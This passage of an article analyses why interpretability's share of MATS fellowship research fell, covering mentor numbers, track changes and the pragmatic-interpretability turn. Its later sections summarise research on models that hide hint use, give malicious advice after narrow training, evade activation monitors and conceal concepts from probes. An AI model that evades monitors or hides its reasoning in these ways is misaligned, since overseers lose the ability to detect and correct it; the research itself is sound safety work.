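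MATS has also spread its places among more mentors. It had 2.7 trainees per mentor in the winter of 2023–24 and 1.7 in Summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. These figures may exaggerate the decline, since MATS has sometimes counted people who supervise together as one mentor. A group of ten trainees took the places of four average mentors in winter 2023–24 and would take the places of eight in Summer 2026, so a program that wants to support a wide range of mentors now has more reason to limit very large groups.

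Programs can lower interpretability's share by adding other subjects, without turning down any interpretability mentors. By early 2026, subjects outside the three main technical areas made up about 30% of the program, up from 21% two years earlier. Security had about 9%, governance 10% and agency 12%. If interpretability had kept its 56% share of the three main areas, this growth would still have reduced its share of the whole program from 44% to 39%. The rest of the fall to 26% came from the shift towards evaluations and control.

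The Autumn 2026 tracks on biosecurity and on founding and field-building could reduce interpretability's share slightly further. If they took 15 of 120 places and MATS divided the rest as it did in early 2026, that share would fall from 26% to 23%. If a donor instead paid for 15 additional places, interpretability would keep the same number of places.

MATS no longer gives interpretability its own track, which is the change most visible to applicants. It used to name its tracks after research agendas. Kidd explained that the new tracks reflect how people work and what kind of person does the work, more than their theory of how to make AI safe. Interpretability now falls mostly under the empirical track, which MATS defines by "its methods rather than any single research agenda".

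This doesn't reduce the number of interpretability places, but it may affect what newcomers choose. Someone who would once have ticked "interpretability" on the first form now ticks "empirical" and later sees streams in other subjects alongside the interpretability ones. Many summer 2026 applicants applied in more than one area, but without comparable figures from earlier cohorts, it's impossible to say whether the new tracks encouraged them to.

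The new tracks also make MATS's mix of research harder to follow from outside. MATS used interpretability as a category in the winter of 2024–25 and again a year later, so outsiders could compare its share. To get a similar figure for Autumn 2026, they would have to read every stream's description and decide which ones count as interpretability.

Evidence of a deliberate shift is weaker at other programs. ARENA has added a week on evaluations since 2023, which makes interpretability a smaller part of the course. SPAR asked for mentors in both AI safety and governance for its spring 2025 round, but that doesn't show it decided to reduce interpretability's share. ERA was already planning to give most of its places to governance in 2024, so it had no interpretability majority to reduce.

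### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers were also changing what interpretability involved while MATS was changing how many people worked on it. On 1 December 2025, Nanda announced in a post that his team at Google DeepMind had turned to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now looks for the most useful thing it can do for safety with whatever partial understanding it can get, instead of trying to explain a network completely. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* reproduces the post in order to criticize it.

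Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. Google DeepMind's team had hoped the autoencoders would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts. Before the announcement, János Kramár and others on the team had published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The autoencoders had been disappointing as a basis for probes and had done poorly at making a model forget chosen information. The team stopped prioritising them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

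The team also lists more general obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Networks represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. Self-repair can make experiments misleading, and a full explanation of an AI agent would have to cover its long written reasoning and how it reacts to what its tools return.

A pragmatic project begins with what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would clearly help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognize a test. Researchers cannot experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task, a similar problem they can measure today, such as reducing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. They then have to check that any change in behavior came from the lower awareness and not from a side effect of editing the activations.

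The team recommends starting with the simplest method that could work, such as rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and inventing something more complicated only if simpler methods fail.

Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team tries to limit this to two weeks before looking for a task that would show whether the discovery matters. In a ten-week fellowship, that would leave eight weeks for the task.

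Proxy tasks can also give misleading results. For example, a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks something like "I should lie now" might get a perfect score on a test full of such thoughts and miss every careful deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a good score could be misleading, and to change the task if it no longer measures what they care about.

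The team considers reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. When Labenz asked whether MATS still had room for ambitious research, Kidd was more encouraging. He thought AI systems might eventually do decades of technical work in a short period, so it was worth developing long-term research directions for them to continue. He mentioned Timaeus and Simplex, whose researchers mentor at MATS, as promising but more speculative bets in interpretability.

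### What trainees now study

Several papers that MATS lists with its Winter 2025 cohort fit the pragmatic description, although the work on all of them either began before Nanda's announcement or may have come from neighboring cohorts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, trainees working with Nanda and Arthur Conmy, both interpretability mentors, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which anyone with access to the models could measure from their answers alone. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned in writing first.

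Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, two other trainees, helped develop a method called Diff Mining for finding out what a model has learned from additional training. The researchers run the original and the retrained model on the same text and subtract one set of logits from the other:

d = z(retrained) − z(original)

If d is often high for words about cooking, even in text unrelated to food, the extra training was probably about cooking. Many earlier methods for comparing two models need their activations, but Diff Mining needs only the scores the models give to possible next words. It identified the subject of the training better than the leading alternatives. It also found more than a third of the biases that the researchers had planted in models, without prior information about them.

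Some trainees left mechanistic interpretability before their mentors announced a change. Tan explained his move in December 2024, almost a year before Nanda's post. MATS lists him as its trainee on *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of models trained to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

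Andy Arditi, who had found the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, also worked on a project about models' written reasoning. He and his colleagues trained models to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer, then rewarded them for wrong answers that the hints suggested. Models with the initial training exploited a hint without revealing it in 6% of their answers, compared with 88% for models without it.

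The streams for Autumn 2026 also emphasize specific dangers. One group studies "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves someone's interests, and another studies how future models might come to scheme against their developers. A third builds monitors that detect scheming from an agent's behavior, without access to its activations. Researchers at Anthropic offer projects on model internals, but also on control, oversight, security and several other subjects. MATS also expects fellows in the empirical track to be able to explain how their research reduces the risks of frontier AI, not just why it would make a good paper.

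### How much of the fall is relabeling?

If interpretability mentors supervise work on written reasoning, a count of interpretability streams overstates how many trainees study model internals. But the count also misses people in other streams who study them.

A researcher's label can easily change. Kidd listed Erik Jenner under interpretability in 2024 and named him as an oversight and control researcher in January 2026. *RL-Obfuscation*, which Jenner wrote with the trainee Rohan Gupta, could go in either category. They trained models to evade monitors that read activations, and found that monitors judging each token separately were easy to fool, while those judging a whole passage were much more robust. A program that counts the project as control work reports less interpretability than one that classifies it by its methods.

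*Neural Chameleons* is also hard to classify. Its mentor, Scott Emmons, was on the oversight and control list in 2024, but the project also involved interpretability. The researchers trained a model to hide harmless concepts from probes whenever the prompt warned that it was being probed for them. When the warning named deception instead, the model hid that too, even from probes that weren't used in training. The researchers then examined the model's activations to find out how it did this, which is interpretability by almost any definition.

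Reviewers of the field have also begun to separate the two kinds of interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) treats pragmatic interpretability, which is based on simple tools such as probes and steering, as an agenda of its own. Google DeepMind's team says that its new work is no longer mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter. But labels affect statistics, because mechanistic interpretability can seem to shrink when a mentor renames her research without changing it.

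But relabeling can't explain most of the fall at MATS. Interpretability's share dropped by 21 percentage points between the two winters, equivalent to 16 people in the later cohort. Interpretability mentors had an average of 2.6 trainees each, so to produce that drop by relabeling alone, MATS would have had to move six mentors' groups into other categories. If all six had gone into oversight and control, two thirds of the 24 trainees in that category would actually have been doing interpretability. The pragmatic turn also came too late to cause the fall, since Nanda announced it more than ten months after the later cohort began.

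### Policy or the growth of other subjects?

MATS announced that it would reduce interpretability's share, and after the share fell, it said it had done this on purpose. This is good evidence of a deliberate policy. But by then more researchers in other subjects also wanted to mentor, so the share might have fallen anyway.

Mentor applications give a rough way to separate these explanations. In the winter of 2024–25, MATS accepted 44% of all mentor candidates. At that rate, 10 or 11 of the 24 interpretability candidates would have got in. With groups of the same size, they would have had about 27 of the 77 places, or 35%. Interpretability's actual share was 23%, so MATS's choices among the candidates account for about 12 of the 21 percentage points it lost. The other nine reflect changes before selection, such as who applied to mentor.

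Some of the 12-point drop may not have resulted from policy, since the advisors may have rated the interpretability candidates lower. But MATS could easily carry out the plan because it was free to accept some lower-rated candidates for the sake of diversity.

Interpretability was still the most popular subject among applicants in 2024, so declining interest among newcomers is a poor explanation for the initial fall in its share. MATS attributed its plan for Summer 2024 to its research priorities and the mentors available, and did not cite a request from its funders.

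The growth of other subjects probably explains more of what has happened since. By early 2026, Kidd described a fairly even mix, which he attributed to picking top researchers in every category and making some extra choices for diversity. Interpretability had regained a few percentage points by then. Oversight and control had fallen from 31% to 18%, although MATS had never announced a plan to cut them.
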